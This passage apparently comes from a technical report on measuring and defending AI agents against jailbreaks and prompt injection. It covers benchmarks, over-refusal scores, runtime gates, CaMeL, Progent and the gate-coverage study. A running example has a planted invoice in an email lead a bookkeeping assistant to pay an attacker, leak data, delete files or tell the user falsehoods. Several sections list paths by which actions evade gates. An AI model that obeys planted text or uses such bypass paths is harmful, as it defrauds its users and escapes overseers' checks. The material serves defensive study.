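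An ordinary benchmark could stand in for an attack test if more capable models were reliably harder to attack. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) looked across safety research for similar relationships between capability and safety. The title refers to presenting a gain in general capability as progress on safety.

They first put the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks into a table B, with one row per model, and rescaled each column to mean 0 and variance 1. They then found PC₁, the set of weights on the benchmarks that captures the most variation between models. The capability score of model i is:

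Capability score = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single score accounted for about 71% of the variation. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability and safety scores, with the safety scores arranged so that higher meant safer.

The correlation between capability and robustness was positive on some benchmarks and negative on others. On ANLI, a set of reasoning questions people wrote to fool the language models of 2019, it was 81.5%. On three sets of jailbreaks, it ranged from −28.4% to −42.8%, so more capable models tended to resist slightly less often. With 26 models, a correlation has to be at least about 39% in either direction for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and only one of the three jailbreak correlations is that strong.

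ANLI may track capability more closely than the jailbreaks do because understanding a question helps a model answer it, while understanding a forbidden request doesn't make the model refuse. Ren and colleagues suggest instead that fixed adversarial tests are more likely than dynamic attacks to turn into capability tests. That fits ANLI, whose questions are hard for a weak model but easy for a strong one. It fits the jailbreaks less well, because they were also fixed texts, carried over from attacks on other models.

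The summary of Cisco's report cites similar work as linking single-turn attack success rates to capability, but the jailbreak results weakly suggest the opposite.

Later tests of agents found little connection between a model's capability and how easily it was attacked. In the competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, the correlation between 13 models' attack success rates and their scores on GPQA Diamond, a hard science exam, was −0.31 (p = 0.3). More capable models were slightly harder to attack, but with so few models, the true correlation could lie anywhere from about −0.74 to +0.29. The organisers of the 2025 competition also found no consistent relation. Neither result rules out the stronger trend that Panfilov and colleagues measured for jailbreaks.

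The competition's organisers conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability. The FORTRESS results support this. Llama 3.1 405B had a risk score of 22.65, against 46.98 for a smaller model in the same family, but GPT-4.1 did worse than the older GPT-4o on most topics. Someone choosing between two leading models can't infer their resistance to attack from their scores on ordinary performance benchmarks.

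### Pairing attack scores with usefulness

Refusing to answer lowers a system's score on an ordinary benchmark but raises it on an attack test unless the tester also measures how the system handles legitimate work.

FORTRESS builds this second measure into every case by pairing each of its 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on a similar subject, written by the same expert. One pair concerns a famous robbery in Boston in 1950. The harmful request is for ways the thieves could beat modern security systems, and the harmless one is only for an account of what happened. A model that refuses anything about robbery will do well on the harmful request and badly on the harmless one.

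Each harmful request has its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions about the tested model's answer, such as whether it names particular ingredients. Three other language models answer each question, and the majority answer counts. The tested model's risk score is the average share of questions that get a yes. Another language model checks whether the tested model refused each harmless request, and the share of refusals is the over-refusal score.

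Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score of the 26 models, 14.09, but it refused 21.8% of the 500 harmless requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only 1.4% but had a risk score of 66.29. OpenAI's o1 refused 5.2% and had a risk score of 21.69, so it answered about 83 more harmless requests than Claude, with a risk score less than eight points higher. A ranking by risk score alone would put Claude first and leave out how often it refused harmless requests.

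The FORTRESS risk score is an average degree of harm, so it isn't an ASR. A score of 14 could mean that a few answers were very harmful or that many were slightly harmful. The harmless requests are deliberately close to forbidden subjects, so a model that refuses 21.8% of them will refuse a far smaller share of ordinary requests. Every test is a single message, so FORTRESS can't show how either score would change in a longer conversation.

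For agents, the second measure is benign utility, preferably measured both with and without an attack. In *INFUSE*, attackers reached their goal against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 8.4% of cases, but the share of users' tasks the model completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when the planted text was present. Such an attack might fail to take the bookkeeper's money but still leave many genuine invoices unpaid.

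Conley and Chang report no comparable measure for their 15 models. Nova 2 Lite's multi-turn ASR of 7.89% could come from careful judgment or from frequent refusals, and a firm would want to know which before choosing it. (False blocks have costs of their own for users.)

### Which differences are only of degree

Contamination affects ordinary benchmarks too, because their questions leak into training data. Conley and Chang cite a survey of 210 safety benchmarks that lists contamination among the common faults, and Knight and colleagues keep a private set of questions because of it. The remedy in both fields is new material that developers haven't seen. A defender of ordinary benchmarks could say that they share most of the other problems as well, since developers also choose which results to publish.

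Attacker benchmarks and ordinary benchmarks also differ by degree in how they select items. ANLI picked questions because models got them wrong, much as a red team picks attacks. This can make comparisons between models unfair, since a test collected against one model tends to find that model's particular weaknesses. Knight and colleagues tried to limit the problem by having their experts develop the requests against models from several companies, in roughly equal shares.

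Ordinary performance benchmarks also give one-sided evidence, because a model that solves a problem has shown that it can, while one that fails might have succeeded with better instructions. But poor testing of ability makes a system look worse than it is, which gives the developer every reason to try again, whereas poor testing of security makes it look better, and the developer may be content to stop.

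Attacker benchmarks differ in kind from ordinary performance benchmarks because attackers react to defenses. Exam questions don't change in response to a model learning to answer them, so a fair sample of this year's questions is some guide to next year's. But if a firm fixes the weakness a fraudster has been using, the fraudster will look for another, and the invoices in the firm's old test will no longer resemble the ones it receives.

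## What runtime gates check and where they sit

The firm can't write a test for an invoice the fraudster hasn't thought of yet, but a gate will have to decide on it when it arrives. The information the gate can use depends on where it sits. An enforcement point is a place in the system where a gate receives an event and can stop it. The request to pay the timber merchant can pass through as many as seven enforcement points.

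### Seven enforcement points around one payment

The bookkeeper asks the assistant to pay the invoice that came this morning. A gate on user input checks this request before the model receives it. The request is honest and the assistant hasn't fetched the invoice yet, so the gate can't detect the fraud. This gate is better placed to catch a jailbreak. A block here stops the task before it starts, and the user can reword the request and try again.

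The assistant then fetches the email. A gate on retrieved content checks the invoice before it enters the prompt, and may also have access to the sender's identity. It has no information about what the model will do with the text, and a notice that a supplier has changed banks may be fraudulent or true. If the gate withholds the whole email, the assistant can't pay the invoice. If it removes one suspicious passage, the task can continue, possibly with some information missing. A gate that screens only fetched documents misses text planted in a tool's description or in the agent's memory.

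The model writes messages to the bookkeeper as well as tool calls. A gate on model output can stop a message that contains forbidden advice or private data. It can also remove web links and images to block leaks, since an image address can carry data to whoever runs the server it points to. But this gate checks only the model's account of its actions, which may not match what the model did. Withholding the message that confirms the fraudulent payment doesn't reverse the payment, and it leaves the bookkeeper unaware that the money has gone.

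A gate on proposed tool calls can block a payment before it is sent. It receives the tool's name, the payee's account and the amount in separate fields, and it can look up the account in the supplier list. Unless the system also records where each value came from, the gate can't distinguish an account number supplied by the bookkeeper from one in a stranger's email. If the gate blocks the call, the agent usually receives an error message and can try another way to finish the task.

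If the call goes ahead, the payment tool contacts the bank over the network. A gate on outgoing traffic can check the destination, and also the contents if they reach it unencrypted. The legitimate payment and the fraudulent one go to the same bank, so a list of permitted destinations lets both through. The list would stop the assistant from sending customer records to an unknown server, but not from emailing them through the firm's usual mail provider. A blocked request looks to the assistant like a failed connection.

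The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles every request to open a file, start a program or use the network. A gate in the kernel can check the file path or network address and which program made the request. It has no record of what the bookkeeper asked for, and it can't distinguish a payment from any other connection to the bank. A kernel gate is more useful when an agent runs commands, because it also applies to programs that the agent starts outside its normal tools. When it blocks a request, it may kill the program and end the task.

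The system can also hold the payment until a person, here the bookkeeper, approves it. The bookkeeper can ring the timber merchant to check, which none of the other gates can do. But the bookkeeper sees only what the system puts on the screen, and if the agent wrote the summary, the attacker's text may have influenced it. The task also has to wait until somebody answers, and a person who has approved forty legitimate payments that day may not check the next one carefully.

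### Detector gates and policy gates

A software gate can reach its decision with a learned model or with fixed rules. A detector gate uses a learned model to give each input x a score s(x), such as an estimated probability that a text contains planted instructions. It blocks the input if:

s(x) ≥ t

The operator chooses the threshold t. Suppose the firm receives 2,000 emails a month, two of which are attacks, and the detector catches both but also flags 1% of the legitimate emails. It will block about 22 emails a month, 20 of them legitimate. A higher threshold would let some of those 20 through but might also miss an attack.

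A policy gate applies fixed rules. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define such a gate as a function:

g(tool name, arguments, system state) → {allow, reject}

For the firm's payee check, the arguments include the account number, the system state is the supplier list, and g returns "allow" only if the account is on the list. g doesn't call a language model or change anything in the system, so the same inputs always produce the same answer. If there are several gates, they run in order and the first rejection stops the call. The agent receives the reason for the rejection instead of the tool's result.

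Reddy and colleagues tested four of these gates on a simulated airline service desk. The booking tools would carry out any well-formed request, even if the airline's written policy forbade it. Without gates, 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures left the booking database in the wrong state with no error message. With the gates, its success rate over 50 tasks rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain.

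Most of the blocked actions were an agent's mistakes, so this wasn't mainly a test of security. But in one task, a user lies to get a cancellation that the policy doesn't allow. With two of the models tested, the agent handled this correctly in all 16 runs with the gates on and in at most one of 16 without them. The cancellation gate checks the booking record, so the user's lie doesn't affect it.

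Gates with fixed rules can still block correct actions. Reddy and colleagues compared every blocked action with the correct solution to its task. All 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct, but 40 of the baggage gate's 42 were false. Even after a correct block, the agent doesn't always complete the task. In one case, the agent repeatedly triggered the same gate and failed all five runs.

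A policy gate also needs a check that can be decided from the system's records. Records can show whether an account is on a list, but usually not whether a message reveals too much about a customer. When an agent tries to write or share something, *FlowSeal*, the gate in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), uses fixed rules to allow trusted destinations and block untrusted ones. For other destinations, a separate language model compares the proposed content with the protected records and decides whether to allow the action.

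### Failing open and failing closed

A gate that crashes or loses contact with the database it needs can either fail open, which lets the action go ahead unchecked, or fail closed, which stops it. Reddy and colleagues made their gates fail open so that bugs wouldn't create new false blocks. That was reasonable for a simulated airline. In the firm's payment system, if the payee check failed open, a fraudster who found an account number that crashed it would get paid. Failing closed avoids this, but it also stops all payments while the supplier database is down.

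The operator also has to decide what a working gate does with an action that no rule covers. Progent, a system that restricts an agent's tool calls, blocks any call that no rule allows. A gate with this default could still fail open if its software crashed.

### CaMeL and the flow of information

The payee check compares an account number with a list, wherever the number came from. An information-flow gate tracks where data came from. It labels data, carries the labels along as the agent uses the data, and checks them before a tool runs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) sets out two rules.

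The first rule allows an action with real consequences only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted. Once the assistant has read an invoice from outside the firm, that text may have influenced its next step, so the payment fails this rule even if the invoice is genuine.

The second rule concerns secrecy. Let S be the people who may read a piece of data and R the people who would receive it. The agent may send the data only if everyone in R is also in S:

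R ⊆ S

If only the firm's staff may read the customer list, the agent can't send it to a stranger. This rule limits what a hijacked agent can leak, but it doesn't prevent an attacker from hijacking the agent.

*SPIDES* (2026), a system for agents that use web browsers, relaxes the rules for tools that only send data. If no outside text has influenced the agent, the call may proceed whoever receives the data, on the assumption that the user meant to send it. If outside text may have influenced the agent, the call may proceed only if the recipients are permitted to read the data. Otherwise, *SPIDES* prompts the user.

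CaMeL has more detailed labels. According to *SPA* (2026), each value carries a record of its origin and who may receive it, and each tool has its own policy about those records. CaMeL also separates control from data, according to *APPA* (2026). The user's request determines which steps the agent may take, while outside content can supply values for those steps.

The bookkeeper's request has two steps, fetching the invoice and paying it. A planted instruction to send out the customer list would add a third, which CaMeL blocks because the bookkeeper didn't ask for it. A false account number is harder to stop because it only changes a value in a payment the bookkeeper did request. CaMeL's label shows that the number came from an outside email, and the payment tool's policy can reject numbers from that source. If the developer forgot to write that policy, the payment goes through. *SPA* calls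 this dependence on separately written tool policies a drawback of the design.

Such a policy would also refuse the account number in a genuine invoice, because that too comes from an outside email. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system, AgentCap, allows a value from an untrusted source if the same value also appears independently in a trusted one. The timber merchant's real account would pass because it is in the supplier list. AgentCap then issues a signed, short-lived token for the call, and a separate gateway checks the token before forwarding the call to the tool.

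Labels can also stop a legitimate task partway through if everything the agent does after reading an outside document counts as untrusted. *APPA* therefore answers a refused call with a list of remedies, such as completing a required step first or handling the outside text in an isolated sub-task. It also checks tool results before they enter the agent's prompt.

### Progent and the permissions a task needs

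CaMeL follows data, while *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts which tools an agent can call and with which arguments. It applies the principle of least privilege, giving the agent only the permissions its task needs. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments. For the invoice, the rules might allow the assistant to read mail from the timber merchant and to pay accounts on the supplier list up to $5,000. Progent applies the forbid rules first, then the allow rules, and blocks everything else. By default, the agent receives an error message that gives the reason for the block and repeats the user's task, but a blocked call can also end the run or go to the user.

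Writing rules by hand for every request would take too long, so a language model drafts them from the request and the list of tools, before it has read any outside content. The assistant may then learn something that calls for different rules, and the model can propose an update. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that the current policy P allows. The new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if it allows nothing that P does not:

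A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An SMT solver, a program that can prove logical statements, checks this condition. Any other update is an expansion and needs approval, either from a person or from settings chosen in advance. Without approval, the agent's permissions can only shrink, which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. In their AgentDojo tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

The guarantee covers updates that expand the policy, but an attacker can also do harm through an update that narrows it. Suppose the first policy lets the assistant pay any account. After the assistant reads the false invoice, the model that updates the policy narrows it to allow payments only to the attacker's account. The new policy allows fewer calls, so the solver accepts it. The firm can prevent this with a fixed rule that forbids payments to accounts outside the supplier list, because Progent doesn't let a task's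 policy override such a rule. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't stop attacks that need only the permissions the task requires, or attacks that affect only the agent's written answers.

Confinement also depends on who approves the expansions. In their main test, Shi and colleagues had the system accept every expansion, to imitate a careless user, so the low attack success rate they report for that test came from the rules alone. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted text in a tool result could lead the update step to loosen the rules, and nothing would stop this if the system accepted every expansion.

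### Actions that never reach a gate

Shi and colleagues check tool calls on the grounds that all of an agent's outside effects pass through them. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) shows that this isn't true of every agent. For example, a tool call may start a program that keeps running after the call has returned. The gate checks the command that starts the program, but not what the program does later.

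Toyoda and colleagues list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can lead to an effect, including calls to tools on the same machine or on other machines, commands that start new programs, and direct network connections. For each of eight placements, they worked out which paths cross an enforcement point. A placement's coverage is the share of the 15 paths that do.

| Placement of the gate | Paths checked, out of 15 | Other paths it may stop | What the gate can read |
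|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | None | Nothing |
| Gateway for tools reached over the network | 1 | 3, depending on the set-up | Contents of requests that pass through it |
| The same gateway, with direct network traffic blocked | 1 | 1 blocked outright, 4 depending on the set-up | The same |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct network traffic blocked | 3 | 1 blocked outright, 4 depending on the set-up | The same |
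| The agent program's own permission system | 5 | 1, depending on the set-up | Tool name, arguments and session |
| The agent's permission system plus a gateway | 5 | 1, depending on the set-up | Both kinds of information |
| A rule engine inside the agent program | 5 | 1, depending on the set-up | Argument values |
| The kernel | 13 | 1, depending on the set-up | File paths, network addresses and program history |

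A gate in the kernel has by far the widest coverage but the least information about what the activity means. It can detect that a program opened a file, but not which tool call or user request led to it. It also picks up activity from programs unrelated to the agent. The only path it certainly misses is a tool that works entirely in the agent program's memory. Based on the documentation for CaMeL and Progent, Toyoda and colleagues place both inside the agent program, where a gate checks five paths.

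Five paths bypass a runtime gate placed anywhere below the kernel. The agent program can read or write files directly, send a request through a helper program on the same machine, hand a job to a scheduler, or leave a program running in the background. A tool server can also send a request back into the agent.

Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining placements below the kernel gives a gate more information but no more coverage. This holds for those five paths but seems too strong as a general claim. Blocking direct network traffic stops a path that gates inside the agent program never check, so a firm that used both would stop more paths than with either alone.

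The researchers then tested their analysis on working systems. They replayed the same 15 actions under each placement, without a language model, so that every run was identical. The actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the matching numbers are a coincidence. The gates included Microsoft's agent governance toolkit and a kernel tool called ActPlane. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and the researchers compared this record with each gate's log. An action counted as checked if it reached the gate, as prevented if something other than the gate's policy blocked it, and as bypassed if it took effect without reaching the gate.

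Before each run, they sent an action the gate was supposed to refuse and went ahead only if the gate refused it, because a gate that has started isn't necessarily working yet. When a gate logged a block, they checked the sensor's record to make sure the action hadn't happened.

The results below the kernel matched the analysis. The agent's permission system and a gateway, running together, checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, such as writing a file or opening a direct connection, took effect unchecked. ActPlane checked seven of those eight actions but none of the tool calls, because it monitors only certain kinds of kernel event. Adding ActPlane to the other two gates would have checked 14 of the 15 actions in this workload, but nobody ran that combination.

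ActPlane therefore covered much less than is possible from the kernel. The figures for the 11 untested paths, including every entry that depends on the set-up, come from analysis alone. The list of 15 paths may also be incomplete, since the researchers drew it up in discussion with two AI models and can't prove that they found them all.

A gate can also check an action and make the wrong decision. If an attacker's account is on the firm's supplier list, the payee check will run and allow the fraudulent payment. Coverage limits what a gate could stop, and tests with attacks are still needed to find out what it does stop.

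### Gates in products on the market

Toyoda and colleagues tested gates that somebody had chosen to install. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (AIRQ; Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, June 2026) reviews 100 products of ten kinds, from coding agents to customer service systems, to find out which gates agents come with. Adversa AI, which leads the project, sells security for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in finding weak defences.

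Nobody attacked the agents for this review. An automated AI pipeline collected public documents and research, scored each product and checked the scores, and people reviewed the results it flagged. According to Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, each product gets 0 to 3 points for each of five kinds of defence:

- filters on input
- isolation of the agent from the rest of the computer
- controls on actions, including human approval
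- filters on output
- monitoring

The total, D, runs from 0 to 15. It covers only the default settings, so a safeguard that the customer must turn on doesn't count. Controls on actions earn at most 1 point if a user can switch off approval in a single step or permanently exempt a type of action.

The points also depend on the evidence. A defence can earn 3 points only if outsiders can verify it, 2 if the vendor has documented it in technical detail, and 1 if the reviewers can only infer it. The method is inconsistent, because elsewhere it limits a closed product's unverifiable defences to 1 point. Either way, a strong defence that a vendor keeps private may score no higher than a weak one.

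Output filters were the weakest of the five defences. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* reported that every agent that operates a computer through its screen scored zero on them. Neelou and colleagues also say that none of the 100 agents has a prompt-injection classifier on by default. This is hard to confirm from public documents, since a vendor could run one on its own servers without announcing it.

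Only 17% of the defence points rested on public evidence. The other 83% may describe defences that work well, but a buyer has to take that on trust. Neelou told Help Net Security that "independent verification" in the review means evidence from public sources, as opposed to confidential vendor documents.

The review found that 37% of the products log activity well but do poorly on the other four defences. In 38% of them, the agent can complete an irreversible action before any monitoring could react. Human approval tends to weaken with use, because people click "always allow" to avoid being asked again. Agents that run business processes had the best controls on actions, mostly inherited from the software they are built into. Even in these products, the agent may choose the evidence that the person sees before approving.

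AIRQ also combines its ratings into one score. With A for how exposed the agent is to attack and B for how much damage it could do if compromised, both on scales from 1 to 10, the formula is:

Score = B × (A·D/7 + 5)/(A + 5)

A higher score is meant to be better, but the score rises with B, the agent's power to do damage. An agent with exposure A = 6, B = 8 and defences D = 5 scores 6.75, which AIRQ's guide labels "minimal risk". Another with the same exposure, twice the defences (D = 10) and far less power to do damage (B = 2) scores 2.47, or "critical risk". More powerful agents score higher by design, because the score is supposed to show how much capability a company can safely adopt. The separate defence ratings are more useful for assessing an agent's gates.

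Those ratings apply to the product as the vendor ships it. A firm will be better protected than the ratings indicate if it turns on optional isolation and adds its own payee check, and less protected if its staff have clicked "always allow" on payments.

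## How attack results guide the placement of gates

A firm whose assistant has done badly in an attack test has to decide which gate to add first. The overall ASR is little help, because it counts a stolen payment and a deleted file alike and leaves out how the attacker caused either. The individual successes contain that information, and a developer can use them in five steps:

1. Log each successful attack as a chain of steps, from the planted text to the harm.
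2. Find a step that many of the chains share.
3. Put a gate where that step crosses an enforcement point.
4. Measure benign utility with the gate on.
5. Attack again, because attackers move to what is left.

### One hundred successes against the bookkeeper's assistant

Suppose testers attack the bookkeeper's assistant, with no gates in place, until 100 attacks have succeeded. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) For each success, they log where the planted text was, which tool calls the model wrote after reading it, where the arguments in those calls came from, and what harm followed. For the false invoice, they log that the text was in an email, that the model then wrote a payment call with the account number from the invoice, and that the money was stolen.

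| Outcome | Successes | Last step before the harm | What could stop it there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to a new payee | 60 | A payment call with an outsider's account number | A check on the recipient |
| Message to an outsider | 25 | A message call with an outsider's address | A check on the recipient |
| Deletion | 10 | A delete call on the firm's own files | Approval, or a delay before files disappear |
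| False answer | 5 | A reply to the bookkeeper | No gate on actions |

A gate is better placed at a step where a fixed rule can tell the attack from legitimate work than at the first step of the chains. In all 100 chains, the assistant first reads something an outsider wrote. Reading outsiders' invoices is part of its job, so a gate there would need a detector to pick out the malicious texts, and Nasr and colleagues got past every detector they attacked most of the time.

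The payments and messages share such a step. In 85 of the chains, the assistant sends money or data to a recipient who is not in the firm's records and whom the bookkeeper never mentioned. A single rule can cover both tools by requiring the recipient to be on the supplier list, in the firm's address book or in the bookkeeper's own request. Checking payees alone would have stopped 60 of the attacks, and checking message recipients too would have stopped another 25. This assumes that every payment and message crosses the enforcement point, but *guardscope* found that an agent's actions often do not.

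The recipient check can't stop the deletions, because they have no recipient. The bookkeeper sometimes wants files deleted, so the firm can't forbid deletion. It could require approval for each one. Or it could have the delete tool move files to a folder that keeps them for 30 days, so that nobody has to decide which deletions are malicious.

In the five remaining chains, the assistant reads a planted text and then tells the bookkeeper something false, for example that the timber merchant has rung to confirm new bank details. The model writes no harmful tool call, so a gate on actions has nothing to stop. The bookkeeper may then make the payment on the bank's website, where the assistant's gates don't apply. The firm would need a different safeguard, such as a rule that staff confirm new bank details by ringing a number already on file.

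### Weighting the successes by harm

The recipient check stops 85% of the successful attacks, but it may stop a much smaller share of the harm. Suppose the firm estimates an average cost for each outcome.

| Outcome | Successes | Average cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to a new payee | 60 | $2,000 | $120,000 |
| Message to an outsider | 25 | $1,000 | $25,000 |
| Deletion | 10 | $15,000 | $150,000 |
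| False answer | 5 | $5,000 | $25,000 |

The recipient check prevents $145,000 of the $320,000 in harm, or 45%. A gate on deletions would stop only ten attacks but prevent slightly more harm, at $150,000. If nightly backups cut the average cost of a deletion to $500, the ten deletions would cost only $5,000 in total, and the recipient check would prevent 83% of the new total of $175,000. The best place for the next gate therefore depends on the firm's other safeguards as well as on the attacks.

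The counts also depend on what the testers chose to try. Sixty of the successes may be payments because the testers spent most of their time on payments. To estimate the harm from a particular kind of attack, the firm can multiply three numbers:

expected harm = (attempts by real attackers) × (ASR) × (average cost of a success)

A benchmark supplies only the second. The first is usually a guess, and the third takes judgment when the harm isn't financial. Anthropic used a severity scale when it reviewed real sessions of its coding agent. The scale, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, rates a fully reversible change to a local scratch file at 0, deleting rows from a live company database at 7, and irreversible harm to the whole company at 10.

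### NOMOS and the recipient rule

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, found the same concentration on recipients in AgentDojo's banking tests. Their system turns a written policy into fixed rules for a policy gate. A language model drafts the rules beforehand and ordinary code checks them for defects, so the gate itself makes no model calls. For the simulated bank, it produced three rules:

- Money may go only to recipients whom the user has named or who already appear in the account's transaction history.
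- A new password must come from the user.
- The agent may not make a change that nothing in the user's messages asks for.

Seven of the nine attacker goals depended on who the recipient was. The password rule covers another, and the third rule covers the last, in which the attacker redirects a payment the user has already scheduled.

Yu and colleagues explain formally why so few rules can cover so many attacks. For an attack x, let π(x) be the set of properties that the harmful tool call must have, out of those the gate can check. Two attacks x and y belong to the same class if:

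π(x) = π(y)

The gate needs at most one rule per class. Rewording a false invoice doesn't change the class, because the payment still has to go to an unknown recipient.

The researchers used the open model Gemma 4 26B as the agent. Without the gate, the standard attack succeeded in 46.5% of cases. With the gate on, they ran 288 cases of that attack and 144 of an adaptive one. In 183 of these 432 cases, the agent tried to make a call containing the attacker's account or password, and the gate blocked every such call. These blocked calls are better evidence that the gate works than the 0% attack success rate alone, because an agent could also achieve that rate by ignoring the planted text.

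Some harmful payments still went through. In eight of the 288 standard cases, the agent responded to the planted text by paying someone already in the transaction history, for a total of $710. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 cases, for a total of $41,250. Most of that came from four payments of $10,000, in a task where the user had only asked a question. AgentDojo counts these cases as failed attacks because the attacker received nothing, but the user lost the money. The average loss per case was $89 with the first model and $3,750 with the second, a difference that a count of cases would not show. A rule that ties each payment to a request for that particular payment might prevent these losses, but Yu and colleagues have not tested one.

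The rules also didn't stop some attacks in AgentDojo's other suites. In the travel suite, five of 140 attacks on Gemma succeeded. In four, the attacker only wanted the agent to recommend something to the user, which is the same problem as the bookkeeper's false answers. In the office suite, the gate stopped Llama from emailing data to attackers but let it delete 37 of the user's emails across eight cases. AgentDojo counted those attacks as failed too, because the data never left.

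The recipient rule reduced benign utility far more in the Slack suite than in banking. In banking, utility fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, a drop small enough to be chance with only 16 tasks. In Slack, it fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Legitimate Slack tasks often involve following a link or writing to a channel that the agent found by reading, and the rule can't distinguish those from an attacker's links and channels.

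In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill in a file. The gate blocks the genuine account number as well as the attacker's, because both appear only in that file.

Yu and colleagues work for Corners, a company that has not released the gate's code. They wrote the banking policy themselves for a benchmark whose attacks were already public, so their rules may fit those attacks better than a real bank's policy would.

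### Checking a gate before it goes live

A firm can replay old logs to catch some bad rules before it runs any new tests. Yu and colleagues took records of tasks that an agent had completed without a gate and counted the tool calls that a proposed rule would have refused. One rule, for a simulated phone company, had passed all the automatic checks on its wording and format but would have refused 47 of 49 requests for payment in those successful runs.

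In another case, the model turned an instruction to identify customers first into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer. These included the two tools the agent needed to identify customers, so it could never have used any of them. The automatic checks found this error.

### Adding a second gate

If an attack can get past one gate, a second one may still stop it. Let p₁ be the share of attacks that pass the first gate, and p₂|₁ the share of those that also pass the second. Then:

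P(pass both) = p₁ × p₂|₁

Suppose each of two gates, tested alone, lets through 10% of attacks. If the gates fail independently, 10% of the attacks that pass the first will also pass the second, so 1% pass both. But if 60% of the attacks that pass the first also pass the second, 6% pass both, which is six times as many as with independent failures.

Gates often fail together because whatever gets an attack past the first may also get it past the second. A planted text that looks like an ordinary office note may fool two detectors for the same reason, which is why stacking detectors did little for the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked. A payee check is more likely than a second detector to stop what the first one misses, because it doesn't depend on how the text reads. To find out how much a second gate adds, testers should run it on the attacks that passed the first.

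In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) measured several layers around an agent that runs commands on a computer. Separation of duties is an old accounting principle that nobody may both propose and approve a sensitive transaction. In Jing's system, the agent proposes an action, a gate with fixed rules judges it, a separate program carries it out, and an auditor reviews the log.

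The tests assume that an attacker already controls what the agent proposes. The benchmark has 313 cases, including 54 legitimate tasks and 122 attempts to get a disguised forbidden action past the gate. Five of these attempts could never have run on the machine, so Jing excludes them and calculates the "effective" success rate from the other 117.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded, out of 117 | Effective success rate | Share of the previous row's successes that remained |
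|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 98.3% | |
| Rule-based gate | 51 | 43.6% | 44% |
| Full set of controls | 36 | 30.8% | 71% |
| Full set plus operating-system sandbox | 9 | 7.7% | 25% |

The sandbox limits what any program can change on the computer, however the attacker disguises the command. It stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that had passed everything else. The middle step is harder to interpret because Jing added several controls at once, including a fixed format for requests.

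One of Jing's controls checks, before the system runs an approved file, that nobody has changed it since the approval. This check has no effect on the figures in the table and stopped none of the 117 disguised actions. But it raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3% in a separate set of 31 cases, which were mostly attempts to tamper with an approved action or misuse an approval. A developer who tested only disguised actions might have removed the check as useless.

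The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox would behave. Jing also ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox, and 66 of those runs gave a usable result. Five of the 66 attacks took effect (7.6%), but the model had not predicted that any of those five would succeed, even though the two percentages are close. Stronger evidence comes from running 88 attacks with the sandbox on and again with it off. Turning it off allowed 45 more to take effect, and no attack worked only with it on.

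At first, the full system appeared to block 11 of the 54 legitimate tasks (20.4%). Jing reviewed them and found that the sandbox model had wrongly treated five read-only tasks as attempts to write. The system did block the other six, a false-block rate of 11.1% (95% confidence interval about 5% to 22%). The rule-based gate caused none of these false blocks, which happened because the sandbox allowed changes in fewer folders than the gate did, so an action could pass the gate and then fail. Matching the two lists of folders should remove many of them.

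Jing is the study's only author and used a single Windows computer. Jing also counted every request for human approval as granted, so the success rates would be lower wherever somebody reads the requests carefully.

### Opus 5 with and without safeguards

Anthropic's browser test of Claude Opus 5 is a more recent example of layering. The attacker succeeded in 3.7% of attempts without added safeguards, and in none of the 129 scenarios with them. According to Anthropic's system card, the safeguards, called auto mode, have two layers. Probes inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and a classifier then checks the model's tool calls and can block dangerous ones.

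The results for older models are better evidence of how well the safeguards work, because Opus 5 resisted most attacks by itself and left only about 48 successful attempts for the safeguards to stop. Against Opus 4.8, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards, or about 406 of 1,290. With auto mode on, one succeeded. Auto mode also reduced the success rate against Claude Mythos 5 from 29.7% to zero.

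The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, overstates these results, because zero successes in 129 scenarios is still consistent with a true attack success rate of about 2%. The browser table compares the model alone only with the model plus both layers, so it doesn't show how much each layer contributes.

The probes alone did less well in Anthropic's other tests. When Opus 4.8 operated a computer through its screen, probes reduced the attacker's success rate only from 7.14% to 5.11%, and the attacker broke eight of the 14 scenarios with probes, compared with seven without them. In coding tests, probes reduced the rate against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%. According to VentureBeat, an attacker with 200 attempts at an earlier model, Opus 4.6, in a screen-based test succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

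Improving an existing layer can help as much as adding a new one. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with its original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. If the attacks were comparable, the original safeguards let through about 95% of those that succeeded against the model alone, and the improved ones let through about 18%.

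### How many false blocks a gate produces

Attacks are rare in ordinary use, so a gate with a low error rate can still block far more legitimate actions than malicious ones. Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls a day, of which ten are malicious, and its gate wrongly blocks 0.5% of the legitimate calls:

0.005 × 999,990 ≈ 5,000 false blocks a day

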